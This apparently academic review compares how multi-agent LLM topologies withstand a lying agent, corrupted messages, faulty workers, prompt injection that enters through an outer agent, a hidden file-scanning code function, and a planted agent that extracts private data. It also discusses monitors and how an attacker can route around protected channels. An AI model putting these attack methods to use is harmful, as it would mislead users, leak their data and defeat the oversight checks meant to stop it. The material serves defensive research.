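The results for harmful content cover only a complete graph, so they can't show whether topology matters. Five agents running GPT-3.5-Turbo had instructions to produce dangerous text, and a sixth was honest. An automatic moderation tool gave the attackers' messages an average toxicity score of 0.920 and the honest agent's 0.097. Yu and colleagues interpret this as strong resistance, but the honest agent's task was only to take part in a discussion, and nobody had asked it for anything harmful. In a published transcript about bomb-making, it talks about teamwork and ethics and never takes up the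 request. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse a direct request.

### Where the liar sat

Yu and colleagues publish three graph measures for each system. Network efficiency depends only on the graph, while eigenvector centrality and the share of shortest paths that the liar can tamper with also depend on the liar's position. Eigenvector centrality gives an agent a high score if its neighbours have high scores. The scores *x* satisfy

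λ*xᵢ* = Σ *xⱼ* (summed over the neighbours *j* of *i*),

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, and the squares of all the scores add up to 1.

For a chain of six agents, the published value of 0.232 fits only if the liar is at an end. The value would be 0.418 with the liar in second position and 0.521 in third. The tree's value of 0.512 fits a liar at the root. The appendix confirms both positions and also places the star's liar at the centre. The appendix results for these positions are identical to the commonsense results in the main table.

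The star's value, 0.544, doesn't fit a plain star. Let *h* be the hub's score and *o* the score of each of the five outer agents. In a plain star,

λ*h* = 5*o* and λ*o* = *h*, so λ = √5 and *h* = √5 *o*.

Since *h*² + 5*o*² = 1, the hub scores 0.707. If the outer agents also form a ring, each of them has two more neighbours, and

λ*h* = 5*o* and λ*o* = *h* + 2*o*, so λ² − 2λ − 5 = 0 and λ = 1 + √6 ≈ 3.449.

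Then *h* ≈ 1.449*o*, and the hub scores 0.544, the published value. This graph is the star-ring, known in graph theory as a wheel, that the paper's network efficiency already suggested.

The efficiency figures come from counting steps between the fifteen pairs of agents. In a plain star, five pairs are one step apart and ten are two steps apart, which gives (5 + 10/2)/15 = 0.667. In a wheel, ten pairs are one step apart and five are two steps apart, which gives (10 + 5/2)/15 = 0.833, the published figure. The paper's value for the share of shortest paths that the liar can tamper with, 0.500, also matches a wheel, while a plain star would have 0.833.

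The paper's text doesn't list the links in each graph, so the wheel is inferred from these numbers. Three separate measures match it.

| Graph | Links | Network efficiency | Liar's centrality | Honest agents next to the liar | Accuracy on facts, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, liar at the end | 5 | 0.580 | 0.232 | 1 | 84.2 |
| Complete graph | 15 | 1.000 | 0.408 | 5 | 80.4 |
| Ring | 6 | 0.667 | 0.408 | 2 | 78.2 |
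| Tree, liar at the root | 5 | 0.600 | 0.512 | 2 | 75.0 |
| "Star" (wheel), liar at the hub | 10 | 0.833 | 0.544 | 5 | 66.8 |

The liar was in the least central position in the chain but the most central one in the star, so the difference between 84.2% and 66.8% could come from the graph's shape, the liar's position, or both.

The liar's position fits the factual results better than network efficiency does. Accuracy falls steadily as the liar's centrality rises, with one tie between the ring and the complete graph. Yu and colleagues measure this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical). Tau between centrality and accuracy is −0.90 on both factual and commonsense questions. Between network efficiency and accuracy, it is −0.20 on factual questions and −0.40 on commonsense ones. One would expect a negative value for centrality, since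 an influential attacker should lower accuracy, but Yu and colleagues treat it as a failure of the centrality measure. However, five graphs are too few to prove the relationship, and it disappears on mathematics questions.

The number of links explains much less. The chain and the tree have five links each, yet they ended nine points apart on factual statements. The complete graph has more than twice as many links as the ring or the tree and did better than both, though its lead over the ring is within the noise. Yu and colleagues also tried a layered graph of six agents and a grid of nine, which ended at 85.2% and 85.6%. These are slightly above the chain, which has the fewest links possible for a connected graph of its size.

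If the "star" is a wheel, the most useful comparison is with the complete graph, because in both the liar speaks directly to all five honest agents. Each honest agent hears two honest neighbours in the wheel and four in the complete graph. The group in the complete graph ended 13.6 points higher. With the liar's reach held fixed, additional links between honest agents seem to have helped, which is the redundancy effect that the theory predicts.

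Position doesn't explain everything, however. Yu and colleagues moved the liar in three graphs, using the commonsense questions, and the changes in final accuracy were all within the noise. Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 55.5% when the liar moved from the star's hub to an outer position, from 65.4% to 67.5% when it moved from the end of the chain to the second position, and from 57.5% to 58.0% when it moved from the tree's root to the agent below.

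The star remained the weakest graph even with the liar on the outside. In this wheel-shaped star, an outer agent still speaks directly to three of the five others, which may be why moving the liar mattered so little. Yu and colleagues did not repeat the test with factual statements, where the liar had done the most damage, or put the liar in the middle of the chain.

### Later experiments that move the liar or change the rules

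Later work supports the ranking's finding that a liar at the hub of a star is very damaging. The good result for the chain and the middling one for the complete graph are much less consistent across studies.

Even within *NetSafe*, switching models changed the order of the graphs ranked between the best and the worst, and it affected accuracy more than any change of graph did. With Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, accuracy on true-or-false factual statements started at 76% to 79% and fell to 28.6% in the chain, 20.0% in the tree, 18.9% in the complete graph, 15.1% in the ring and 9.4% in the star. All five results are far below the 50% expected from guessing.

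In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, six agents debated for ten rounds, in tests covering six model families and two datasets. The average attack success rate was 65% with the attacker at the hub of a star, 24% with the attacker at an outer position, and 33% in a complete graph. The star was therefore both the most and the least vulnerable arrangement, depending on the attacker's position. An outer agent can mislead an honest hub, as *BlindGuard* warns, but this worked much less often than corrupting the hub itself.

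Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, varied both shape and position in a game. Five honest agents running Qwen3.5-9B each start at a whole number from 0 to 20 and try to agree on one number within 20 rounds. They see only their neighbours' numbers and messages. A sixth agent either cooperates or acts as an insider that tries to prevent agreement. The table gives the percentage of games in which the honest agents agreed, over 800 games per condition.

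| Graph | Sixth agent's place | Sixth agent plays along | Sixth agent is an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | Any | 38.4 | 17.7 |
| Ring | Any | 10.9 | 1.7 |
| Chain | End | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Chain | Middle | 12.9 | 2.5 |
| Star | Outer | 80.4 | 88.1 |
| Star | Hub | 24.1 | 1.8 |

Ju and colleagues conclude that the insider's position matters more than the graph's density. The star results support this well, because moving the insider from an outer position to the hub turned a harmless attack into one that nearly eliminated agreement. The chain results are poor evidence for it. With the sixth agent at the end of the chain, the honest agents agreed in only 2.6% of games when nobody interfered, so an insider could barely reduce agreement further.

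Whether the lying agent did more damage to the complete graph or the ring depends on the measure. The agreement rate fell by 20.6 percentage points in the complete graph and by only 9.1 in the ring. But the ring lost a larger share of its agreements, 84% compared with 54%, and the complete graph still reached agreement ten times as often under attack. The complete graph's loss also varied a lot between the four batches of games.

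When the insider sat at an outer position, the honest agent at the hub had instructions to be stubborn. It gave the others a fixed number to converge on, and Ju and colleagues think this was enough to neutralise the insider. A stubborn hub suits a game in which any number will do, but in a debate about facts it would help only if its initial answer was correct.

The liar's skill can matter more than the choice of graph. In a test by Ju and colleagues, three honest agents and one insider debated exam questions in a complete graph. The honest agents' accuracy was 68.9% without an attack, 61.0% with an insider only instructed to mislead, and 25.4% with one trained to persuade. The accuracy difference between the two insiders, 35.6 points, is about twice the difference between the best and worst graphs in Yu and colleagues' factual test.

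*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite order, with chains and rings among the most easily swayed and the complete graph among the least. Its five agents, all running the same Qwen or Gemma model, predict from personal data whether someone earns more than $50,000, will reoffend or will return to hospital. The researchers replace one message from one agent with "yes" for a man or "no" for a woman, plus an openly sexist reason. They count how many later decisions differ from those in a run without the replacement.

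With Qwen3-8B, replacing the first agent's message in a chain changed about 25% of the second agent's decisions, and replacing the second agent's message changed 32% of the third's. In a star, replacing the hub's message changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions, while replacing the messages of one, two or three outer agents barely affected the hub. In the complete graph, the average change reached 12% only when four of the five agents' messages were replaced.

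In Chataigner and colleagues' one-way chain, each agent speaks once and the last agent's answer is final, while agents in Yu and colleagues' chain can revise their answers for ten rounds. In Chataigner and colleagues' complete graph, agents can revise their answers for two rounds before a majority vote.

The two studies also measure the damage differently. Chataigner and colleagues try the liar in every position in the chain except the last, and count only decisions made after the false message. Yu and colleagues put the liar at one end and average over all the honest agents, including one five steps away. Both results can be correct, because a chain can protect distant agents and still be dangerous for the next agent in line.

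A model can change many decisions without becoming more biased. In the chain, Gemma-4-26B-A4B changed many of its decisions but on balance moved away from the stereotype, while Qwen3-8B moved towards it. The reaction to a biased argument depends heavily on the model, which fits the difference between GPT-4o-mini and Llama in Yu and colleagues' test of stereotypes.

In the ring, the first agent speaks again at the end and gives the final answer. With Qwen3-8B, a sexist message changed about 14% of its final decisions when the fifth agent sent it directly, and 28% when the fourth agent sent it and the fifth reworded it before passing it on. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that the first agent recognises open bias but misses it in a paraphrase. If so, an honest agent that rewords a false message can make it more persuasive, and a longer path from the attacker is not always safer.

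Group size can also reverse the ranking of graphs by accuracy. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026), which studies how agents correct or repeat one another's errors, compared three graphs using Qwen3-8B and two rounds of discussion. With three agents, the complete graph was the most accurate at 73.3%, followed by the star at 69.0% and the ring at 67.2%. With five agents, the ring was the most accurate at 58.3%, followed by the star at 57.0% and the complete graph at 51.6%.

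## Experiments with a faulty worker or a corrupted message in a division of labour

The agents in *NetSafe* all had the whole question and could revise their answers for ten rounds. When agents divide the labour, a programmer works from an architect's design and a tester checks the programmer's work. The user gets only the finished product, so researchers score these systems on their final output. The chain, which did best on factual statements in *NetSafe*, usually scores worst or close to it.

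### Six systems with a faulty worker

Researchers at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning compared six existing systems, which they sorted into three structures. MetaGPT and Self-collaboration are linear, with each agent handing its work to the next. Camel and SPP are flat, with agents talking to each other as equals. MAD and AgentVerse are hierarchical, with one agent directing or judging others that discuss the work among themselves. All six ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models. The tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, translating text and evaluating text.

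The researchers introduced errors in two ways. AutoTransform rewrites a worker's role description so that the worker makes subtle mistakes. AutoInject leaves the worker unchanged and inserts mistakes into its messages at a chosen rate. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Structure | GPT-3.5, no errors | GPT-3.5, AutoTransform | GPT-3.5, AutoInject | GPT-4o, no errors | GPT-4o, AutoTransform | GPT-4o, AutoInject | Mean fall |
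|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 55.6 | 38.2 | 38.3 | 67.2 | 30.1 | 44.1 | 23.7 |
| Flat | 54.4 | 43.9 | 40.3 | 67.5 | 56.9 | 60.5 | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | 53.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 67.8 | 60.8 | 64.0 | 5.5 |

The drops are measured in points, not as a percentage of the starting score. Much of the gap between linear and flat systems comes from one condition, GPT-4o with AutoTransform, where linear systems lost 37 points and flat ones lost 11. With GPT-3.5 and AutoInject, linear systems lost 17 points and flat ones lost 14.

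The researchers attribute the hierarchical result to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of the same work and can choose between them, while a stage in a line sees only one. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) gives a similar explanation. In that study, an orchestrator that cross-checked its sub-agents' reasoning caught errors before combining their work, and debate between equals had much the same effect, but agents that worked separately corrected nothing.

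The explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because each structure was tested using different software, with its own prompts, rounds and checks. Self-collaboration and SPP took part only in the coding task, so on the other three tasks the linear result comes only from MetaGPT and the flat result only from Camel.

The choice of software strongly affected how far coding scores fell. With AutoInject corrupting about a fifth of the lines in every message from the faulty agent, linear MetaGPT fell from 50.0 to 26.8 and hierarchical AgentVerse from 72.6 to 49.4, a loss of 23.2 points each. MAD, also hierarchical, lost only 8.5 points, while flat Camel lost 32.9, more than linear MetaGPT.

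The same researchers ran a smaller test that comes closer to comparing graphs. They gave mathematics problems to a star and a complete graph, each made up of four GPT-3.5 agents. The star scored 36 without errors, 30 with AutoTransform and 28 with AutoInject, while the complete graph scored 28, 20 and 16. The star lost less both times, but the scores in this task are all even numbers, which suggests a set of 50 problems. If so, the star lost only one problem fewer than the complete graph under AutoTransform and two fewer under AutoInject.

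A hierarchy's good result also depends on which agent is faulty. The main tests put the errors in agents that do the work, not in those that assign it. When the researchers instead applied AutoTransform to the agent giving the instructions, Camel's coding score was 25.3, against 29.3 with a faulty assistant, and MetaGPT's was 22.0, against 26.8 with a faulty programmer. In AgentVerse, a faulty solver lowered the mathematics score from 28 to 20. The score fell to 14 when a faulty critic was added, and to 12 when a faulty planner was added instead of the critic. These differences are small, but they are in the same direction as those in the debate experiments, where a star performed well with a bad outer agent and poorly with a bad hub.

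### A second version of the evidence

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, avoided the software problem by building three workflows in one framework, AutoGen, and got a different order. They ran 100 tasks, such as finding information on a shopping site or repairing a program, and disturbed one message per run. The disturbances were technical faults of the kind networks produce: messages that were lost, late, out of date, cut short or altered. Over 15,882 faults, the workflow they call flat succeeded 53.0% of the time, the sequential one 3.3% and the hierarchical one 3.2%. (The totals are low partly because some tasks count as failures when the supporting evidence is missing, even if the answer is right.)

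In the sequential workflow, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that decides. The flat workflow, despite its name, is the same chain with an extra link that carries the worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent. The hierarchical workflow has one supervisor and one worker, so the supervisor never gets a second version of anything, whereas getting more than one version is supposedly what protected the hierarchies in MAD and AgentVerse.

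Zhou and colleagues' design also favours the flat workflow, because the faults in the worker's report affect the main route but not the extra link. When the worker's report to the verifier went missing, the flat workflow's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than that of either other workflow. When the fault occurred before the two routes separated, its advantage was under one point. In a follow-up with 18 runs per condition, the flat workflow succeeded in every run when the extra link was free of faults and in none when the fault reached both routes.

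The two experiments disagree about hierarchies, but both support the idea that a system withstands a bad message when the deciding agent also receives a correct version of the same information. Using a better model helps much less. Zhou and colleagues found that switching models rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to the flat workflow rescued 19% to 27%. In *NetSafe*, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of graph, but there the agents could answer from their own knowledge.

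According to *AgentCollabBench* (2026), an agent that merges competing inputs tends to discard a constraint that only a minority of them mention. For example, if four agents report that a refund is fine and a fifth correctly reports that the item is non-refundable, the merging agent may leave out the fifth report. This can't happen in a chain, where each agent has only one input.

### One corrupted channel at a time

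In *MESA*, Li and colleagues kept the software the same and varied the graph much more widely. They compared four graphs of five agents (a star, a chain, a one-way ring and a complete graph), two of six agents (a hierarchy and a hybrid), and two random graphs of seven. In each graph, they altered one channel at a time and counted how often a correct final result turned into a wrong one.

The agents ran on five open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and did three kinds of work. The customer-service office handled 20 refund, exchange and warranty cases. A software team of analyst, architect, coder, reviewer and tester wrote 50 short programs. In the third, identical agents debated 75 mathematics and commonsense questions.

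In customer service, the average success rate per channel was about 35% in the chain and 10% in the complete graph. In debate, the highest average was about 7%. The kind of work therefore mattered at least as much as the graph.

Partitioned information explains most of this. If the database agent reports that a return window has expired and the attacker changes the report to say it is still open, even a supervisor that reasons well will approve the refund, because no other agent can read the order record. In a debate about a mathematics problem, an agent that receives a false step can see the question and redo the calculation. The agents in the software team can also check what they receive, because all five see the program's specification.

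Dividing facts among agents causes failures even without an attacker. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) describes groups of four GPT-4.1 agents that had to choose among three towns. All four knew the same seven facts, and each also held one critical fact that the others lacked. The agents did well when each had all eleven facts, so their failures when the facts were divided came from not pooling them rather than from poor reasoning.

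Even in customer service, where only one agent can read the order record in either topology, the complete graph did much better than the chain. This is probably because the database agent sends its report on four channels in the complete graph, and the attacker alters only one of them. The policy and transaction agents still have the true report and can pass it to the supervisor. In the chain, the database agent sends only one copy, which the attacker alters.

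### A channel is not an agent

The complete graph would lose this advantage if the database agent itself sent false information, because all four copies would then be false. The success rate per channel measures only the narrow case in which an attacker controls one channel picked at random.

The chain has 4 channels. At 35% each, an average task has

4 × 0.35 = 1.4

channels on which the alteration would work. The complete graph has 20 channels, which at 10% each gives

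20 × 0.10 = 2.0.

An attacker who can try one channel after another, or who knows which ones matter, therefore has slightly more openings in the complete graph.

A planted agent controls all of its outgoing channels, which means one in the chain and four in the complete graph. If each of the four succeeded 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would succeed

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

of the time, practically the same as the chain's 35%. The true figure could be higher, since four agents that have all received the same false record will confirm it to one another. It could also be lower, if the same few tasks or the same weak model account for most of the successes.

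One of Li and colleagues' tests provides some evidence for the lower figure. An attacker altered three channels at once while a defender protected two others, and the attack succeeded only about 7% of the time in the complete graph. If each alteration had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed 27% of the time. Single alterations in the complete graph almost never worked with two of the five models, so the 10% average must come mostly from the other three. But the three altered channels did not have to share a sender, and true copies of a report could still have got through. Li and colleagues vary how many channels the attacker controls, not which agent they belong to, so their results don't show that a complete graph is safer than a chain against a lying agent.

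An attack on everything that one agent reads comes closer to that case. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) intercepted all the messages sent to one victim and replaced them with instructions from a hostile model. In one test, three GPT-4o agents answered biology questions in AutoGen, and the attacker tried to shift the final answer by four letters, for example from A to E. The attack succeeded 93.1% of the time against the second agent in a chain, 43.9% against the second speaker in a complete graph, and 95.3% against the third and last speaker in the complete graph. In this test, the complete graph was safer than the chain only when an honest agent spoke after the victim.

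The graph mattered much less when the attacker tried to hide an extra function in a program. The function, "safety_check", scanned the user's files without stopping the program from working. It got into the finished code in 77% to 97% of cases across the chain, tree, complete and random graphs. He et al. suggest that the other agents accepted it easily because it didn't interfere with the task.

### Why the chain fails on final output

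In a one-way chain, the last agent's output is the result, and earlier mistakes can affect it only by passing through that agent. Suppose each agent in a chain of five adopts whatever it receives. Altering the message in the first channel misleads four agents, and altering it in the last misleads one. Averaged over the four channels, 2.5 of the five agents are wrong, so average accuracy is 50%. The final output is wrong every time because the last agent is always misled.

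In *NetSafe*, by contrast, no single agent's answer was final, and the honest agents far from the liar raised the chain's average. The two kinds of experiment don't contradict each other, because a falsehood that stays close to where it started does little harm to an average but a lot of harm to a product that has to pass through that point.

Agents often but not always adopt what they receive. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the instructions of a system's first agent and counted how many agents adopted it. In the chain-shaped workflows of LangChain and MetaGPT, the error spread one agent at a time. In five of the six frameworks tested, including some with a reviewer or a quality tester, every agent adopted it.

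A reviewer can't find an error without something to check the work against. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the chain fixed and changing only what its agents could see. The chain solved school mathematics problems in four stages: extract the numbers, set up the calculation, compute, and format the answer. At first, only the first stage saw the problem. The researchers put a wrong step and a wrong answer into that stage's output, and showed the original problem to one, two or all three of the later stages.

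With Qwen3-14B, the fault lowered accuracy on 120 problems from 57% to 21%. Accuracy under the fault rose to 53% when the second stage was shown the problem, and to 60% when all three later stages were. The other three models gained 23 to 39 points in the same way. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers replaced the words of the problem with blanks, so the gain came mainly from the content, not the longer prompt.

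The chain was thus weak in this experiment largely because not every agent could see the task. Bu and colleagues note that no widely used framework is as strict as their first version, and that AutoGen's group chat passes the task along with the messages. They also found that a single call to Qwen3-14B solved 83% of the problems. Splitting the work into strict stages reduced the number solved by more than a quarter, even with no faulty worker or corrupted message.

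The comparison of six systems also tested two remedies. The Challenger adds an instruction to every agent's role description to question the others' results. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads all messages and corrects them. In Self-collaboration, AutoTransform had lowered the coding score from 76.2 to 43.3. The Challenger raised it to 70.7, the Inspector to 74.4 and the two together to 75.0, which recovered 96.4% of the loss. With AutoInject, the two together recovered 93%. These results cover only one linear system on one task.

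The Inspector could read the conversation so far and check the messages against it. Bu and colleagues gave one inspector the original problem and withheld it from another. Seeing the problem raised accuracy by 61 points with Qwen3-14B and by 36 with Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest gain among the four models. With both Qwen models, the inspector that couldn't see the problem changed no results. In a chain with no fault, this inspector lowered accuracy by 19 points with Phi-4 and 13 with Llama.

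Reviewers are also easy to mislead. In all six systems in the 2025 comparison, a comment in faulty code saying that the bug had already been fixed could persuade agents to accept the code.

Showing every agent the original request works for mathematics because the answer follows from the question. It would help little in the customer-service office, where no agent can work out a purchase date from a customer's complaint, so a later agent needs its own access to the record. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of this in which the system checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and fetches it again if not. In the sequential workflow, this check and a resending mechanism together raised successful runs from 0 to 18 out of 18. When the fault also affected the second fetch, no runs succeeded.

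Two systems with the same general shape can also differ in how tightly they restrict their agents. He and colleagues attacked two chains, MetaGPT and ChatDev, with the hidden function. In MetaGPT, the attack succeeded in 76% to 100% of cases, depending on the agent targeted. In ChatDev, it never succeeded through the agents playing chief executive and chief product officer, but it did in 45% to 69% of cases through the chief technology officer and the programmer. They attribute the difference to ChatDev's fixed goal and output for each phase, which leave no room for code in the early phases.

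### Ranking the channels

Within each graph, some channels were also more vulnerable than others. In customer service, the most vulnerable 20% of channels accounted for 59% of successful attacks. Li and colleagues developed MESA, which scores each channel in four steps to predict which are most vulnerable without attacking the system.

1. It computes six measures from the graph alone, such as whether a channel is a bridge, the only connection between two parts of the system.
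2. It runs ordinary tasks and repeats them twice for each channel, once with the channel removed and once with the content of its messages hidden. The change in performance gives two more measures.
3. It ranks the channels of that system on each of the eight measures and puts the ranks on a common scale, with the direction set so that a higher value means a more critical channel.
4. It averages the eight values with equal weights.

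In symbols, the score of a channel *e* is

MESA(*e*) = (1/8) Σ *r_f*(*e*), summed over the eight measures *f*,

where *r_f*(*e*) is the channel's scaled rank on measure *f*. Li and colleagues scored the channels on one half of the tasks, tested the ranking on the other half, and then swapped the halves. They also tried learning the weights from records of successful attacks, which gave no better ranking.

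Monitoring the top 10% of channels on this list covers 33.9% of successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for channels picked at random and 39.6% for the best possible choice with hindsight. At 20%, the figures are 42.9% for MESA and 22.0% for random choice. (Random choice covers more than 10% with a budget of 10%, probably because a chain of four channels can't have less than one monitor.)

The six graph measures alone covered only 16.9% and 24.9%, barely better than chance. A channel's place in the graph was therefore a poor predictor of how dangerous it was. Most of the useful information came from the test runs, which show whether the rest of the system can work without what the channel carries. In the software team, where everyone has the specification, the complete MESA score was only 1.2 points better than chance.

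Choosing channels that cover an attack does not by itself stop it, so Li and colleagues tested prevention by putting a detector on those channels. The detector compares each message with what the receiver has learned from other sources and replaces the message with a neutral placeholder if the two conflict. The table gives the results for customer service.

| Channels monitored | Attacks prevented | Accuracy when not under attack | Detector calls |
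|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, chosen at random | 14.0% | 97.4% | 2,925 |
| 20%, chosen by MESA | 32.2% | 93.3% | 3,105 |
| 40%, chosen by MESA | 33.1% | 92.0% | 6,008 |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% | 13,990 |

Monitoring a fifth of the channels, chosen by rank, prevents nearly as many attacks as monitoring all of them, with less than a quarter of the detector calls. The evidence covers only ten combinations of model and graph, and the 95% intervals are wide, at 21% to 44% for the ranked choice and 0% to 29% for the random one.

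The ranked choice also lowers normal accuracy by 4.1 points compared with random placement. The detector wrongly blocks about 14% of harmless messages wherever it is placed, and a blocked message does more harm on a channel that carries facts nobody else has. The split of information among agents probably also explains why two thirds of attacks get through even when the detector monitors every channel. If the database agent is the only source for a date, the receiver has no other information that could contradict a false one.

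Attackers can use a fixed ranking too. In chains, rings and stars, Li and colleagues protected the two highest-ranked channels against an attacker who could alter three. An attacker who targeted the highest-ranked channels succeeded 9.2% of the time, while one who knew which two were protected and avoided them succeeded 58.3%. When they instead drew the two protected channels at random from the top four before each run, these rates were 12.8% and 47.8%.

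### Channels an outsider can reach

These averages treat every channel as equally open to attack, but an attacker must control a supervisor or its connection to alter its messages. A customer can write to the customer-facing agent and can sometimes influence what the database holds. Li and colleagues found that attacks on internal channels were often the most damaging, with success rates of around 70% in the ring. Attacks on channels from the customer-facing and database agents succeeded 5% to 18% of the time. The database agent's channels were the more dangerous of the two, because the other agents treated its reports as fact and were more sceptical of what came from customers.

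The ranking of the graphs changed when the attacker could use only reachable channels, which meant writing to the company or tampering with its records. The attack then succeeded 16.3% of the time in the star, 5% in the chain and the hybrid, and 4% in the ring and the complete graph. Protecting only the reachable channel that MESA ranked highest lowered the rate to 10.4% in the star and 3% in the chain, and made no difference in the other three graphs. The chain was about as safe as the complete graph against this attacker, so its poor average depends on channels that an outsider would find hard to reach.

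## Experiments where one path is enough: injected commands, leaked data and self-copying messages

The customer-service attacks had to turn a correct decision into a wrong one. An attacker who wants a file deleted or a secret revealed has an easier job, because reaching the right agent once is enough. In the earlier example of an agent with five senders, each bad 10% of the time, the chance of a bad majority was 0.9%, but the chance of at least one bad sender was 41%. With a single sender, both would be 10%. Adding four senders therefore makes a lie much less likely to succeed, but makes a malicious command about four times as likely to succeed.

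A designer can protect a dangerous tool by requiring several agents to approve its use, so that the command again depends on a vote. This remedy doesn't work for a secret, because the other agents can't reverse a disclosure by voting. These figures are for independent senders, but the experiments suggest that real channels are far from independent.

### Commands that enter at an outer agent

Liang and colleagues tested this kind of attack, which they call TOMA, in five graphs. An outer agent reads a web page or file containing the attacker's instruction, and the attack succeeds only if a privileged agent elsewhere in the graph carries it out. They built each graph in three frameworks (Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL) and ran it with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The instructions were either harmful or merely unrelated to the user's task. The table gives the attack success rate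 in per cent, averaged over the nine combinations of framework and model.

| Graph | Unrelated instruction | Harmful instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 67.3 | 61.3 | 64.3 |
| Tree | 65.1 | 56.9 | 61.0 |
| Ring | 61.1 | 53.3 | 57.2 |
| Chain | 58.9 | 49.0 | 53.9 |
| Mesh | 54.9 | 48.0 | 51.4 |

All but one of the individual rates are multiples of 2%, so there were probably 50 attempts per condition and 900 per graph. If so, the standard error of each overall average is about 1.7 points, which puts the 10-point gap between the star and the chain well beyond chance but leaves the chain and the mesh too close to tell apart. The choice of model made slightly more difference than the choice of graph. The average was 50% with GPT-4o and 66% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

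Dividing the work did protect against cruder attacks. Two older methods fooled single agents 37% to 77% of the time but never got any of the three multi-agent systems to carry out a harmful action.

The entry and target positions probably explain much of the difference between the star and the chain. In the chain, hostile text entered at the first of seven agents and had to reach the last, six hops away. In the star, it entered at one outer agent and had to reach another, two hops away through the hub. Liang and colleagues don't report success by number of hops, but they did measure how often the entry agent passed the instruction on, which was about 76% of the time on average. If that rate was the same in every graph, the agents after it let the attack through 71% of the time in the chain and 85% in the star. Six further agents had to cooperate in the chain and two in the star, so the average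 rate per agent was

0.71^(1/6) ≈ 0.94 in the chain and 0.85^(1/2) ≈ 0.92 in the star.

By this estimate, an agent in the chain was no more likely to stop the instruction than one in the star. The chain did better because the instruction had to pass through more agents to reach the privileged one. That advantage would probably disappear if the privileged agent came right after the entry point. In a one-way chain, the attack could not reach a privileged agent placed before the entry point.

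The mesh result seems to contradict the idea that extra channels add exposure. Liang and colleagues argue that redundant checks among agents filter out hostile content. Their model of how that content spreads averages contamination across all of an agent's senders, so clean neighbours dilute it. But their mesh was probably not a complete graph. In a complete graph, all agents beyond the entry points are in equivalent positions, so their predicted contamination would have to be equal, whereas the published predictions for the last three agents are 0.69, 0.66 and 0.59. The predictions for the star's outer agents also differ, so that graph may not have been a pure star either. We therefore can't infer from the mesh figures how a true complete graph, where every entry point is one hop from the target, would perform.

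The chain did worse than the star in another test, where the hostile text spread in all directions instead of being aimed at a particular agent. Liang and colleagues scored how closely each agent's output still matched the original instruction, from 0 to 1. The score was 0.90 at the end of the chain and 0.22 at the corresponding agent in the star. A hub may therefore weaken untargeted text while giving a targeted command a short route.

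Against an attacker who had worked out the graph, even the most favourable combination of graph, framework and model let 40% of attacks through, compared with an average of about 13% when the attacker picked routes at random. (Success also fell in the chain, which has only one route, so the random condition must have changed something else as well.)

The paper's defence, T-Guard, compares what a web page shows with what the outer agent reports about it. If the two don't match, T-Guard estimates which agents the content could have contaminated and restricts what they may do. The attack success rate fell from 55% to 4% in the star, from 46% to 6% in the chain and from 41% to 3% in the mesh. With the defence, the rate was highest in the ring, at 8%.

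Liang and colleagues report that T-Guard blocks 94.8% of attacks, but this figure counts every attack that failed, including those that would have failed without T-Guard. T-Guard stopped about 89% of the attacks that would have succeeded against the undefended systems. Its first check, which doesn't use the graph, detected 91% to 98% of hostile content on its own and wrongly flagged 2.5% to 4.9% of harmless content. This check could therefore account for nearly all of T-Guard's effect.

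TOMA also worked in 17 of 20 scenarios across two existing applications, a research assistant and a stock-trading system. In one case, tampered news text misled both sides of a debate about an investment. The agents were supposed to check each other but agreed because they had read the same false report.

### Private data and a curious neighbour

*Topology Matters* measured how much private data a planted agent could collect. One agent, the target, holds a private document, such as an adoption certificate. The planted agent asks questions while the others cooperate on a task that doesn't need the private details. After at most ten rounds, the researchers calculate the share of private items that someone could recover from the planted agent's final message. The test used 25 tasks with 104 private items, all synthetic, and messages could travel both ways along each channel.

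The next table gives this leakage rate in per cent for six agents. The published averages weight each type of placement equally. In the star, the hub is at one end of the leak in two of the three types, but it would be there only a third of the time if both parties were placed at random. The second column corrects for this using the paper's results for individual placements.

| Graph | Llama-3.1-70B, as published | Llama-3.1-70B, random placement | DeepSeek-V3.1, as published | GPT-4o, as published |
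|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 25.3 | 25.3 | 18.7 | 4.5 |
| Star-ring | 23.6 | 22.4 | 15.0 | 2.6 |
| Star | 23.2 | 18.0 | 16.4 | 2.2 |
| Ring | 17.0 | 19.2 | 12.8 | 3.3 |
| Tree | 15.1 | 15.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Chain | 13.0 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 2.2 |

The complete graph leaked most and the chain least with both Llama and DeepSeek. This is the reverse of what the majority argument implies for false facts. The correction moves the star below the ring. With GPT-4o, the differences between graphs are mostly no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

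Sorting the Llama results by the distance between the planted agent and the target explains nearly all of this ranking.

| Distance | Chain | Tree | Ring | Star | Star-ring | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hop | 25.0 | 26.0 | 29.5 | 28.4 | 26.6 | 25.3 |
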